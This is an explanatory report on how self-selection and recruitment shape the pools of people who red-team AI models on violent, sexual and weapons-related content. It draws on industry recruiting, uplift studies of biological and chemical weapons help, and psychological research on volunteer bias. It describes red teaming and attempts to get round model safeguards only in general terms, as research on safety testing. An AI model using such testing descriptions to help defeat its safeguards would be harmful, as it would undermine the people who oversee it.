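# Self-selection bias in who tests AI models on the most dangerous content

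## What is extreme-content testing, and where do testers choose whether to take part?

Companies that build AI models pay people to attack those models before release. Some of this work concerns bias or misinformation, and some concerns violence, sexual abuse, suicide, terrorism or weapons. Testers can often decline the more extreme topics. Mercor, a company that recruits people to test AI models for its customers, tells applicants that "participation in higher-sensitivity projects is optional". When a project involves violent or sexual material, the customer therefore receives work only from testers who agreed to take part.

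Extreme content is material of this kind, which many testers would find traumatic or which would be illegal or dangerous to produce or spread. An opt-in is an arrangement like Mercor's, in which a person sees a category of content only after agreeing to it. Red teamers have to simulate harmful content as well as look at it, according to *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), and many people would rather not, which gives employers a reason to offer an opt-in. The tester pool, meaning the people who take part in a given round of testing, may then differ from those who declined, and the difference may affect what the developer learns about the model.

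### Red teaming, dangerous-capability evaluations and uplift studies

Red teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it produce harmful or unwanted behaviour. According to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, the US military used the term in the 1960s for teams that modelled how the Soviet Union would behave. They compared six AI exercises and found that they differed in purpose, in who took part and in how much the organisers disclosed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that there is still no consensus on what the term covers. In child safety, for example, testers may check whether a system can generate, transform or describe material connected with child sexual exploitation, or whether it fails to block such material, according to Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*.

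A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give real help with serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. In the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, experts write technical questions about virology, and researchers put them directly to the model, with no ordinary users involved. The score measures the model's knowledge of the subject.

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other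 group. Although the models did very well on written virology tests, they did not detectably help these novices complete the core tasks, but they did help them get further through the steps.

In practice, the labels overlap. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study that Amazon researchers ran on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers call their participants "red teams", but the participants drew up attack plans on paper, some with a model and some without, for experts to grade.

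### Choosing and being chosen

Self-selection bias is an error that arises when people decide for themselves whether to take part, and those who do differ from those who don't in ways that affect the result. Researchers who rely on volunteers usually call it volunteer bias. A skewed pool of testers produces this error only if the skew affects what they find. If everyone who accepted violent projects at a testing firm happened to be left-handed, there would be no reason to expect them to miss anything. But if they accepted because violent text does not bother them, and for the same reason overlooked outputs that would upset an ordinary user, the results would be biased.

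In gatekeeper selection, organisers choose testers through invitations, credentials, vetting or law. The AI company Anthropic did this for the exercise in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested a defence against attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Applicants described their experience of such attacks and answered open-ended questions. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted the highest scorers. It invited 405 people in all, most of them through an announcement on its website.

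The distinction matters in practice because Anthropic could drop the ethics score and admit different people from the same applicant pool, but it could not admit people who never applied, and it has no records on them.

Some recruiters combine self-selection with their own screening. In its job advertisement *AI Safety Red Teamer*, Claru seeks people who are comfortable with violence, hate speech and self-harm in an analytical setting, and says that "emotional resilience is not optional". Readers who doubt their resilience will probably not apply, which is self-selection, and those who do apply must still satisfy Claru.

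### Five points at which the pool narrows

The pool of testers narrows according to who hears of the work, who agrees to do it, whom the organisers admit, which topics each person takes, and who stays. Amazon's study reports numbers for some of these stages. The organisers invited over 7,000 people, more than 2,000 registered, and the study ended with 527 usable participants, about one in thirteen of those invited.

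Organisers largely determine who hears about testing by choosing where to advertise. Amazon advertised through professors, subject experts, student and faculty mailing lists, and social media. Hong and colleagues advertised around Boston, at universities, on recruitment platforms and at community events, and 81% of their participants were undergraduates. An announcement on an AI company's own website reaches people who already read such sites. Most people never heard about these opportunities, so they had no chance to decide whether to test extreme content.

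Self-selection bias in the strict sense begins when testers decide whether to take part. Roughly five thousand of the people Amazon invited did not register. Some may have disliked the idea of planning a mass-casualty attack, even on paper; others may have been busy or never opened the message. Amazon surveyed only registrants about their age, coursework and experience with AI, so the results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. People also differ in how much they know about the work when they agree to it. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat the disclosure of risk to crowd workers, who take small paid tasks online, as an unsolved design problem.

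Employees may be given the same choice more bluntly. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that in 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sent a waiver accepting exposure to violent and sexual content to the staff who train its Grok chatbot and label its outputs. The team later received a note with instructions to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material. These workers were not red teamers, but asking red-team candidates the same question would filter them in the same way.

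Some people have no choice of content. Contractors who grade the accuracy of Microsoft's Copilot assistant review the prompts and images that users send it, and they can decide only whether to keep the job. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents to report that they receive a barrage of requests for sexual images. In *Microsoft Copilot prompt reviewers report being flooded with explicit images* (Endicott, 2026), contractors say the explicit material arrives without warning.

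Organisers decide who can take part, and their criteria differ. Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer* listing requires a degree in a relevant field and at least five years' experience, and another Mercor advertisement restricts the work to the US, the UK and Canada. OpenAI invited experts from anywhere to join its Red Teaming Network, prioritised a spread of countries and fields, and did not require experience with AI. Amazon's chemistry group required at least one college-level chemistry course but excluded anyone who had completed a degree in the subject. Amazon reasoned that a complete beginner could not act on a model's instructions, while a trained chemist would not need them.

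Amazon's rule, which turned chemists away, shows that narrowing the pool of testers doesn't always do damage. A test's target population is the people whose behaviour or judgement it should represent, in this case attackers with a little scientific training. Excluding chemists brought the pool closer to that population, even though it made the pool less representative of the public.

Testers' control over topics varies by organiser. At Mercor, testers can refuse a sensitive project. Claru assigns each person specific models and categories of attack for two to four weeks at a time. Amazon went further, giving every participant a weapon type, a target and a one-page biography of the fictional attacker they were to play. Where organisers let testers choose, their choices can narrow the test even if nobody refuses a topic or finds it distasteful. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced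 testers working under a time limit kept returning to risks where harmful outputs were easy to produce, so harder ones could go untested.

Testers mostly decide for themselves whether to stay, within attendance rules that the organiser sets. In the laboratory study by Hong and colleagues, 25 of the 153 novices left early or missed too many sessions. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of everyone assigned to the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a gap just short of statistical significance. Among the remaining novices, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the gap was significant. Both success rates rose because the people who remained were better or keener. The ratio between the groups hardly changed, from 1.25 to 1.28, because the two groups had lost almost equal numbers. Losing testers can therefore distort a success rate much more than it distorts a comparison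 between randomly assigned groups. However, cell culture upsets few people, so the study cannot show what happens when the content itself drives people out.

### Three jobs for a tester

Whether self-selection damages a test depends on the testers' role. They may find failures, judge how bad an output is, or serve as the subjects whose performance the researchers measure. Much of the literature on human red teaming concerns people who find failures. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts such work by role and lists seventeen works in which people wrote prompts and four in which they evaluated outputs.

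A skewed pool of testers can make a report of no failures less reliable, but it doesn't invalidate the failures they find. If a tester gets a model to produce something harmful, the failure is real, regardless of who the tester was or why they volunteered. Gupta and colleagues make a related point when they call red teaming valuable for "existence proofs" of dangerous capabilities. A report of no failures is only as good as the search behind it. If a pool is much less likely than another available pool to find or recognise some kind of failure, that kind of failure is a blind spot, and readers can't tell from the report that it exists.

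Judges introduce a different problem, because their opinion is the measurement. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe how the testing company Scale AI scores the user's request and the model's response separately, and has cyber experts decide whether the result is dangerous. On 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, produced a violation 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16%. Stricter judges would raise all of these figures and more lenient ones would lower them, perhaps without changing the order of the models. Oathout and colleagues advise defining what counts as a violation before testing starts, which leaves judges less discretion but does not help if the people who wrote the definition share the judges' tolerance.

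When volunteers are the subjects of a study, any skew in who takes part directly affects the estimate of uplift. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that uplift may depend on many user characteristics that researchers do not yet understand, and that AI company staff may have more technical skill than many attackers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most studies of this kind will use college students, who are likely to be motivated and already familiar with AI systems. Such subjects could get more from a model than a typical attacker would, or do well enough without it that the model adds little, so the direction of the error is not obvious in advance.

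A single study can have two pools of people with different skews. Amazon's participants were non-experts by design, while its graders had doctorates, weapons expertise or long careers in the field, and did not know which plans had involved a model. Harsh graders would mark down plans made with and without a model, so some of the difference between them, which is the uplift, would remain. The study also reports the share of model-assisted plans that graders rated as reflecting expert-level instruction, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. Harsh grading would lower these shares directly, because they are not compared with plans made without a model.

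A person can therefore suit one kind of testing and not another. The skilled, conscientious applicants Anthropic preferred are well suited to finding vulnerabilities. But they would poorly represent the average attacker in an uplift study, and nobody chose them to represent what the public finds shocking.

### When does a skewed pool matter?

Wherever people can decline extreme content, some will, and the pool of testers will be skewed in some respect. It is less clear when that skew changes a test's results, and whether anyone has shown this happening in AI testing. Researchers have seldom measured the temperament of AI testers directly. They have measured it in volunteers for other kinds of unpleasant or risky research. Those findings suggest how AI testers might differ, but this remains an inference until someone checks. The claim that the skew leaves dangerous failures unfound goes further.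 An argument from how testing works can make it plausible, but only a comparison of what different pools find in the same model could establish it.

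## Who volunteers for disturbing, risky or transgressive research?

Psychologists and doctors have measured the personalities of people who volunteer for mock prisons, deliberate infection, lumbar punctures and studies of erotica. The most useful studies compare these volunteers with people who signed up for something milder, because anyone who signs up for research is already a little unusual. If testers who accept violent content turned out to be more outgoing than the public, the reason might be that outgoing people are more likely to volunteer for any study, violent or not.

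### Three words in a newspaper advertisement

In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo built a mock prison at Stanford University and randomly assigned male students to be guards or prisoners. He planned to run it for two weeks but stopped after six days because guards were humiliating prisoners and several prisoners had broken down. Zimbardo concluded from the Stanford Prison Experiment that a bad situation can make good people cruel. But the students had all answered a newspaper advertisement for "a psychological study of prison life", and for more than thirty years nobody reported checking what sort of person answers such an advertisement.

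*Let's Go Directly to Jail!* describes how Carnahan and McFarland checked this in 2004. They ran the Stanford advertisement in three university newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, with the pay raised to $70 a day to allow for inflation. They ran the same advertisement without the words "of prison life" in three other university newspapers. The two sets of universities had similar total student numbers, and the researchers chose at random which set got which version. Men who asked for details received an application form and a questionnaire measuring seven personality traits. There was no prison study, and Carnahan and McFarland told the applicants the real purpose of the research once enough replies had arrived.

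The numbers below come from this manuscript. The abstract of the published paper, *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), confirms the design and the direction of all seven differences but gives no figures.

Zimbardo's team had screened its volunteers for stability, so Carnahan and McFarland tried to do the same. They excluded 48 applicants who reported that they or their families had mental health problems or a criminal record, or that they themselves had stolen, fought or vandalised something more than once since the age of 13. This left 30 applicants for the prison study and 61 for the plain one. The prison applicants scored higher on aggression, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism and social dominance (support for some groups ranking above others). They scored lower on empathy and altruism. All seven differences were statistically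 significant despite the screening.

The differences were not large. On scales from 1 to 5, they ranged from 0.25 points per item lower for empathy to 0.68 higher for aggression, and the prison applicants' average was close to the midpoint of 3 on most traits. As a group, they were somewhat more aggressive than the other applicants but not highly aggressive.

Carnahan and McFarland also used a statistical model to predict from a man's seven scores which study he had applied for. The model was right for 73 of the 91 men (80%), but guessing "plain study" every time would have been right for 61 of them (67%). They also tested the model on the same men whose scores they had used to build it, which made the predictions easier. The model correctly classified 57 of the 61 plain-study applicants but only 16 of the 30 prison applicants (53%), so nearly half of the men who applied to the prison study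 had personalities that looked ordinary for a research volunteer. Carnahan and McFarland think that the money attracted some of them.

The three words also put a lot of people off. The universities that first carried the prison advertisement produced 18 applicants who passed the screening, while the matched universities that carried the plain one produced 61. To reach 30, the researchers ran the prison advertisement again at two universities that had already carried the plain one, and got 12 more. This weakens the design, because men there who were happy to join any study could already have applied to the plain one. The second advertisement may therefore have reached a more unusual group than it would have at a university that had carried neither.

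Another worry is that men who wanted a place in the prison study guessed that the researchers were looking for someone tough, and answered accordingly. Carnahan and McFarland checked whether the differences appeared on the questions where such posing would produce them, and mostly they didn't. Prison applicants were no more likely than the others to agree that society should crack down on troublemakers. They were more likely to disagree that people should pay less attention to the Bible, an answer that seems unlikely to help anyone get into the study.

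The researchers then gave the questionnaire to other students. Eighty filled it in as though applying for the prison study, 69 as though applying for the plain one, and 74 without pretending to apply for either. Both groups of pretenders made themselves look more altruistic than the third group did, but they didn't differ from each other on any of the seven traits. This is decent evidence against posing, though it is weaker than it looks because most of the pretenders were women whom the researchers had asked to answer as men would. The comparison among men alone had 26 in one group and 21 in the other, which is enough to detect only a large difference.

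### The argument over Stanford

Carnahan and McFarland acknowledge that their study can't establish that the Stanford guards were cruel because cruel people had volunteered, though the result may suggest it. They didn't put their applicants in a prison, so they don't know how those applicants would have behaved there. They also don't know whether the men who applied in 1971 resembled those who applied in 2004.

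The original data from the Stanford prison experiment contain a hint of self-selection. The participants averaged about 4.57 on a scale of authoritarianism, compared with 3.78 for the 2,099 people on whom psychologists had developed the scale and 4.73 for a sample of prisoners at San Quentin. But the comparison figures date from 1950, and the typical American student may have changed in the two decades before the experiment.

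In 2009 Zimbardo and Craig Haney, who had worked on the original experiment, published a critique. According to McGreal's *The Forgotten Role of Individual Differences in the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2013), which is sympathetic to their critics, Haney and Zimbardo accused those critics of "persistent dispositionalism", the habit of blaming people's characters for behaviour that their circumstances produced. They argued that their original precautions had ruled out any explanation based on personality. They said that the participants had scored in the normal range on personality tests, that guards and prisoners had not differed, and that the scores had not predicted which individuals behaved badly.

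The comparison of guards with prisoners doesn't bear on self-selection, because both groups had answered the same advertisement before Zimbardo divided them at random. The failure to predict individual behaviour is also weak evidence, because there were only 11 guards, who fell into three rough types: cruel, strict but fair, and friendly. McGreal calculates that a study with 21 participants had less than a 9% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of personality, and about a 15% chance of detecting a large one.

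Haney and Zimbardo's claim that the participants were normal is more relevant, but it depends on what the tests measured. According to Carnahan and McFarland, eight of the ten tests had never been linked to abusive behaviour. A volunteer could score normally on all eight and still enjoy having power over people. Haney and Zimbardo also replied that the gap in authoritarianism was small, which is a fair point about a sample this size.

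In their reply, *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*, McFarland and Carnahan (2009) accept that situations are powerful. They object that the Stanford experiment, as a model of that power, leaves out how people come to be in a situation, partly because they choose it and partly because others choose them. In AI testing, these processes would be called self-selection and gatekeeper selection.

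A rival explanation, unrelated to who volunteered, is that the Stanford staff coached the guards. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, an article on how social psychology came to its gloomy view of human nature, cites archives showing that staff coached them to create fear and powerlessness, down to details such as blindfolds and strip searches. In *Philip Zimbardo’s Response to Recent Criticisms of the Stanford Prison Experiment*, Zimbardo (2018) acknowledges that a student acting as warden asked one guard to be "tough", but says that the team banned physical force and never told anyone to be brutal. He also cites a 1979 Australian experiment that compared several prison regimes and concluded that hostility was due mainly to the regime. That experiment is good evidence that regimes matter, but it doesn't show that different recruits would have behaved the same way under the harshest one.

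Zimbardo also says that none of his participants wanted to be a guard, so it is unclear why a taste for dominance would draw anyone to the study. Carnahan and McFarland had anticipated this problem. They asked 42 male students how most people picture prisoners, guards and average men. The students said that people see both prisoners and guards as more aggressive, manipulative and dominating, and less helpful, than the average man. A man who is comfortable with that image might apply whichever role he expects to get.

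Three words in an advertisement changed who applied. That finding is relevant to tester pools, and it doesn't depend on what happened in 1971 or on what made the guards cruel, which is still in dispute.

Carnahan and McFarland also suggest that if the Stanford volunteers were alike, they may have "mutually weakened each other’s constraints against abuse" (quoted from the published paper in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society). Something similar could happen in a team of AI testers who all find violent text easy to read, if each takes the others' calm as a sign that an output is mild. But Carnahan and McFarland did not observe their applicants together, so this is a guess even about prisons.

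### Volunteers for deliberate infection

Research on human challenge trials suggests that people can volunteer for unpleasant research without being nasty themselves, contrary to what one might expect from the prison study alone. In these trials, doctors deliberately infect healthy people, often to test a vaccine. Critics had worried that the trials would attract people who were reckless or badly needed the money.

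Marsh, Magalhaes and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing altruistic motivation in potential volunteers for SARS-CoV-2 challenge trials*, surveyed 1,911 people who had put their names down for a COVID-19 challenge trial by late May 2020. The names came from 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for such trials. No trial had begun recruiting, so these people had expressed interest but had not yet had to act on it. The comparison group was 999 people from a commercial survey panel.

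Both groups rated how likely they were to take various kinds of risk. The scores below are weighted combinations of answers on seven-point scales, adjusted for age, gender, education, income and country. Higher scores mean more willingness to take the risk. The last column gives the share of the variation in scores that is associated with being a volunteer. Marsh and colleagues call anything from 0.06 to 0.14 a medium effect.

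| Kind of risk | Volunteers | Controls | Effect size (η²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical | 1.46 | 2.34 | 0.136 |
| Gambling | 1.40 | 2.34 | 0.107 |
| Health and safety | 2.43 | 2.94 | 0.047 |
| Social | 2.59 | 2.14 | 0.129 |

People who volunteered to be infected with a new and sometimes fatal disease were more cautious than the controls about their health in general, gambling and unethical behaviour. They were bolder in recreation and in social matters, such as challenging norms or authority. The groups did not differ on financial investment.

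The volunteers also scored higher on honesty-humility, a trait that ranges from exploiting people to treating them fairly, and the effect was large (0.156). They scored lower on emotionality, which includes fear and anxiety, with a medium effect (0.090). When Marsh and colleagues asked the volunteers for their top three reasons for taking part, 95.9% chose helping others and potentially saving lives, 79.2% chose contributing to medicine, and only 4.1% chose the money. Their past behaviour fits these answers, as 35.5% had registered as bone marrow donors, compared with 14.7% of the controls.

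The comparison with the controls is somewhat suspect, because 9.6% of them said they had donated a kidney or part of their liver while alive, when the true figure in the population is below one in 100,000. Marsh and colleagues conclude that the answers to this question may be unreliable, but a panel that answered one question carelessly probably answered others carelessly too. Random clicking pulls averages towards the middle of a scale, so it would raise the controls' scores for things most people would never do, such as gambling away a day's income, and lower them for things most people would do, such as disagreeing with a friend. Random clicking alone could have produced some of the pattern in the table.

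Low response rates add to the doubt. About 25% of the volunteers whom Marsh and colleagues contacted completed the survey, as did about 9% of the panel members. The study therefore compares the more cooperative volunteers with an even smaller share of the public.

The volunteers' stated motives don't depend on the choice of control group, although people like to give flattering reasons for what they do. Even allowing generously for that, these volunteers look quite unlike the men who applied to spend two weeks in a mock prison. Part of the contrast may come from the comparison groups, since Carnahan and McFarland compared volunteers with other volunteers, while Marsh and colleagues compared theirs with a survey panel. But the invitations were also very different. The prison advertisement offered $70 a day and a look at prison life, while signing up with 1Day Sooner in the spring of 2020 was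 a way to help end a pandemic.

### Needles, shocks and erotica

Phase 1 drug trials give new drugs to healthy people, mainly to find out whether the drugs are safe. As in challenge trials, volunteers accept a medical risk for no medical benefit, but payment is one of their strongest reasons for joining. *Personality vulnerabilities and adverse event reporting in phase 1 clinical studies* (Skommer, Gunesh and Polasek, 2024) reviewed earlier comparisons between phase 1 volunteers and the general population. The volunteers were repeatedly lower in neuroticism, a tendency to worry and become distressed. They were higher in extraversion, openness to experience, disinhibition and psychoticism, a trait closer to tough-mindedness than to mental illness. The review gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how large these differences were.

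They also cite a study in which people who agreed to a lumbar puncture, where a doctor inserts a needle into the lower back, were more impulsive than people who declined. This is closer than most comparisons to an opt-in for extreme content, because it includes both people who accepted an unpleasant procedure and people who refused it.

The temperament of phase 1 volunteers may affect trial results. Neurotic people tend to report more side effects, so a group of unusually calm volunteers may make a drug look safer than it is. But Skommer and colleagues note that calm volunteers may be reporting accurately while anxious people report too much, and that current evidence can't settle which group's reports are more accurate. The same ambiguity would arise if calm testers rated an AI model's violent output as less disturbing than anxious testers did, and someone would have to decide whose ratings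 suited the purpose.

Robert Rosenthal and Ralph Rosnow wrote some of the best-known early work on volunteer bias. According to Skommer and colleagues, they suggested in 1975 that people who volunteer for clinical research tend to be more unconventional than those who don't, and to want more excitement and approval. Unconventionality and a desire for approval seem a slightly odd combination, and the summary may merge different people who volunteer for different reasons.

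Excitement is the motive for volunteering with the most direct support. Psychologists call an appetite for new and intense experiences sensation seeking. *The role of individual differences and attitude in willingness to participate* (Lolansen, Howard and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier research on who agrees to take part in studies. In one of these studies, by Oswald and colleagues, volunteers scored higher on sensation seeking than non-volunteers. Another, by Thomas (1980), is more informative because it varied the invitation. Sensation seekers were keener than other people to join studies that sounded exciting but, as Carnahan and McFarland note in their review, no keener to join studies that sounded dull.

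It is hard to predict whether sensation seekers would be over-represented among testers of extreme content. Trying to break a model's safeguards may sound exciting, but grading several hundred violent outputs against a rubric probably doesn't, even though the content could be the same.

Carnahan and McFarland cite a 1985 study by Saunders and colleagues of who volunteers for research on erotica. Men and women with more sexual experience were more likely to volunteer, as were women with more positive attitudes to sex. Carnahan and McFarland don't report effect sizes for this study. If the finding holds for AI testing, people who opt in to sexual content will tend to be more at ease with it than those who decline.

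Pain experiments offer only thin evidence that volunteers are unusually fearless. In *The influence of a manipulation of threat on experimentally-induced secondary hyperalgesia*, Bedwell, Louw and colleagues (2022) sent 26 healthy adults a description of the procedure, then gave them intense electrical stimulation on both forearms. The experimenters tried to make the volunteers fear for one arm by telling them that its skin was fragile, but the volunteers reported no more pain, anxiety or sense of threat for that arm than for the other. Bedwell and colleagues list a biased sample as one of seven possible reasons. People who agree to electric shocks may be hard to frighten, and the researchers had also excluded anyone with a history of anxiety disorders or depression. But they had no data on people who read the description and declined, and any of the other six reasons, such as the volunteers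 trusting the experimenters to keep them safe, could explain the result.

Morbid curiosity, an interest in death, violence and other grim subjects, is the obvious trait to measure in people who agree to look at gore. It differs from sensation seeking, since someone who often reads about murders might still avoid roller coasters. None of the studies of volunteers described here measured morbid curiosity. Morbidly curious people seem likely to accept violent or gruesome material more readily than others, but that is an inference from the meaning of the term, and these studies give no effect size for it.

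Even ordinary research attracts an unrepresentative group of volunteers. In the studies that Lolansen and colleagues list, people who answered an invitation to take part were more agreeable than those who ignored it. One of these studies also found them less neurotic and more conscientious, and another found them more open to experience. But a study of willingness to give samples to a biobank found a link with trust in medical researchers and none with personality. Trust could matter in AI testing too, since someone who distrusts AI companies may not want to work for one, whatever the content.

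### Volunteers with troubles of their own

Phase 1 volunteers seem calmer than average, but some invitations attract people who are more distressed. In *Self-selection biases in psychological studies*, Kaźmierczak, Zajenkowska and colleagues (2023) used three advertisements to recruit people in Poland for paid interviews. The first asked for people who had recently been through a critical event, such as bereavement or job loss, and had been in a low mood since. The second mentioned the critical event but not the mood. The third asked about ordinary life events. The researchers also approached 100 people in their local communities who had never applied to join a paid psychological study.

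Every participant answered 119 yes-or-no questions about symptoms of personality disorders, which are lasting patterns of thought and behaviour that cause problems for a person or for others. The researchers counted each person's symptoms and how many disorders that person appeared to have.

| Group | People recruited | Average symptoms | Average number of disorders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical event and low mood | 32 | 39.81 | 5.71 |
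| Critical event | 45 | 31.00 | 3.45 |
| Ordinary events | 50 | 26.47 | 2.62 |
| Had never volunteered | 100 | 20.25 | 3.14 |

The number of symptoms rises steadily as the invitation gets darker, and group membership accounts for about 22% of the variation, which is a large effect. The groups differed in more than the sadness one would expect from an advertisement for people in a low mood. In the low-mood group, 71.4% met the questionnaire's criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, compared with 30% of those who had never volunteered.

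These percentages can't be right as diagnoses. Kaźmierczak and colleagues cite estimates that between 4.4% and 13.4% of Europeans have a personality disorder of any kind, yet the people in their sample who had never volunteered averaged more than three each. The questionnaire is a screening tool and seems to flag many people who don't have a disorder. Its results are more useful for comparing groups than for estimating how many people in each group are ill, and even the comparisons are mixed. Volunteers for the study of ordinary events reported more symptoms than people who had never volunteered, but appeared to have slightly fewer disorders. On a separate questionnaire about borderline personality, the groups showed no reliable difference in the intensity of symptoms.

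Kaźmierczak and colleagues also looked at 720 members of an online survey panel, who collect points for taking part in studies and exchange them for prizes, which is closer to how crowd workers come to test AI models. The panel members averaged 14.08 on an anxiety scale and 13.35 on a depression scale, compared with 11.06 and 10.07 for people who had never volunteered. The paper reports small effect sizes of 0.22 and 0.25 standard deviations, but these seem to be mistakes. The averages and standard deviations printed beside them give about 0.77 and 0.79, which is close to what psychologists usually call large. However, some of the extra anxiety may have come from the COVID-19 pandemic, because the panel members answered during it and the researchers had finished the face-to-face interviews before it began.

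### What carries over to AI testing

Volunteers in these studies don't share a single personality. Applicants for a mock prison were a little more aggressive and less empathetic than other applicants. People who offered to be infected were, if anything, unusually considerate. Phase 1 volunteers worried less than average, while online panel members were more anxious. Someone predicting what testers of extreme content are like can therefore find a study to support almost any answer, depending on which volunteers they think testers resemble.

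The effect of the work's description on who agrees to do it does seem to carry over. The evidence for this effect is better than the evidence for any particular trait, because Carnahan and McFarland, and Kaźmierczak and colleagues, each changed the wording of an invitation and got different people. In a smaller study cited by Carnahan and McFarland, Lyon and Greenberg invited female students to help an experimenter, whom they described to some as exploitative and to others as nurturing. Daughters of an alcoholic parent were more willing to help the exploitative one, and other students preferred the nurturing one.

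Recruiters of AI testers describe similar work in different ways. Claru's advertisement, which demands resilience, might attract people with low neuroticism, as phase 1 trials do. If the same tasks were advertised as a way to protect children from abuse, they might attract people more like the challenge-trial volunteers. Carnahan and McFarland cite research in which sympathetic people were more likely to volunteer for studies of helping people in distress, so inviting people to make a chatbot safer for suicidal users could attract more empathetic testers. It could also attract people who have been suicidal themselves, if Kaźmierczak and colleagues' results are a guide. These predictions are extrapolated from studies in which nobody was testing an AI model.

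Motives matter as well as wording, and people in the same pool can have different motives. Nearly half of the prison applicants had unremarkable scores, perhaps because they wanted the money. Higher pay for extreme content might therefore make a pool more ordinary by attracting people who would not have agreed out of interest. It might also attract people who dislike the material but need the income, which is a different problem. AI testers' reasons for taking the work are partly documented, and may differ from those of students or trial volunteers.

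Red teaming also differs from a research study in ways that limit the comparison. Most of the volunteers described here agreed to something lasting from an hour to a few weeks, and many had only said they were willing. A tester may do the work for months, and those who find it unbearable can leave, which changes the pool again. Researchers in most of these studies also recruited people to observe, whereas red teamers have to be skilled at the work. If organisers select applicants for skill, the pool's temperament may depend more on what kind of person acquires that skill than on who opts in.

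Screening for stability doesn't necessarily remove the skew. Carnahan and McFarland excluded 48 applicants across both studies and kept 30 from the prison advertisement, and the seven differences remained. An organiser may be right to protect people with a history of mental illness or violence by rejecting them as testers, but the remaining testers will still have read the description and decided to apply.

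A tester's agreement to work on violent content is weak evidence about their character, and so a poor basis for judging them. Even where the average difference was clear, the groups overlapped heavily, and a model using seven personality scores failed to identify 14 of the 30 men who had applied to live in a mock prison.

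## Who tests AI models on harmful content today?

People test AI models on harmful content through at least five routes: as employees of the company that built the model, as outside experts it invites, as contractors or crowdworkers, as contestants hoping for a prize, or as volunteers at a public event. These routes admit different people, and outsiders know much more about some routes than others.

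Much red teaming now has no human attacker. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, and people did the attacking in only 38 of them. The expertise organisers asked for ranged from none to a professional licence, and they offered fixed pay, prize money or just the chance to make AI safer. But the review covers only published work, and companies do a lot of their testing in private.

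### Company staff

Employees who test their own company's models may work on a dedicated red team or in a department that handles abuse, responsible AI or legal compliance. According to Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, they usually have secure jobs and understand how models work, but they may not be able to refuse a testing request. They may get to choose whether to work with extreme content only when they take the job, or they may never get that choice.

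Gillespie and colleagues also argue that these employees "may have little training in any other relevant proficiencies", such as linguistic, historical, legal or ethical ones, because employers don't ask for such training or reward it. They work at Microsoft and have studied this kind of labour, so the claim deserves some weight. However, it comes from an essay that they say isn't based on a particular piece of empirical research or on inside information from Microsoft. They support the claim mainly by analogy with social media companies, which at first relied on their own engineers and other staff to judge harmful posts and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities.

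Some direct evidence comes from China. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people for *Organization Matters*, recruiting them through LinkedIn, X, WeChat, Discord and referrals from earlier interviewees. The first two interviews helped shape the questions, and the formal study covers the other 15. Six of these 15 worked on AI risks inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent testing companies and two worked on government projects.

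The red teamers' average age was 26, the oldest was 35, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. Only two were women. Their teams ranged from 4 to 50 people, and one was made up of four part-time interns. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system.

One of the two women, who worked on e-commerce, said that most of the people who tested pornographic output on her team had at first been men. Those who said the material made them uncomfortable moved to other work or left. Managers replaced them with women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to quit, and eventually women did all of this testing. If her account is accurate, managers chose testers largely by who they believed could bear the material, and the women's own wishes may have mattered little.

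This is one person's description of one workplace. But if other companies do the same, the people who see the most explicit material may be mostly women, and the study would underrepresent them because 13 of its 15 interviewees were men.

Another interviewee said that his company looks for unusually aggressive users of AI systems and adds them to its professional red teams. That could make its testers more like real attackers than a team of engineers would be. Ren and colleagues also found that 11 of the 15 had high hopes for automated testing tools but didn't rely on the available ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. So humans still did much of the testing in these organisations, even though a large majority of the methods in published research are automated.

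### Invited experts

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes in some detail how OpenAI puts together a group of outside testers. The company's staff first decide which areas need testing, based on early test results, past problems with content and how people are likely to use the system. Ideally, they also write down for each area what the risk is, who might be harmed, and who or what would cause the harm.

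Staff then look for people who suit those areas. The best mix may vary by profession, education, gender, age, location and language. For GPT-4, a language model, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it was more interested in people with experience of misleading images, bias and how images represent different groups.

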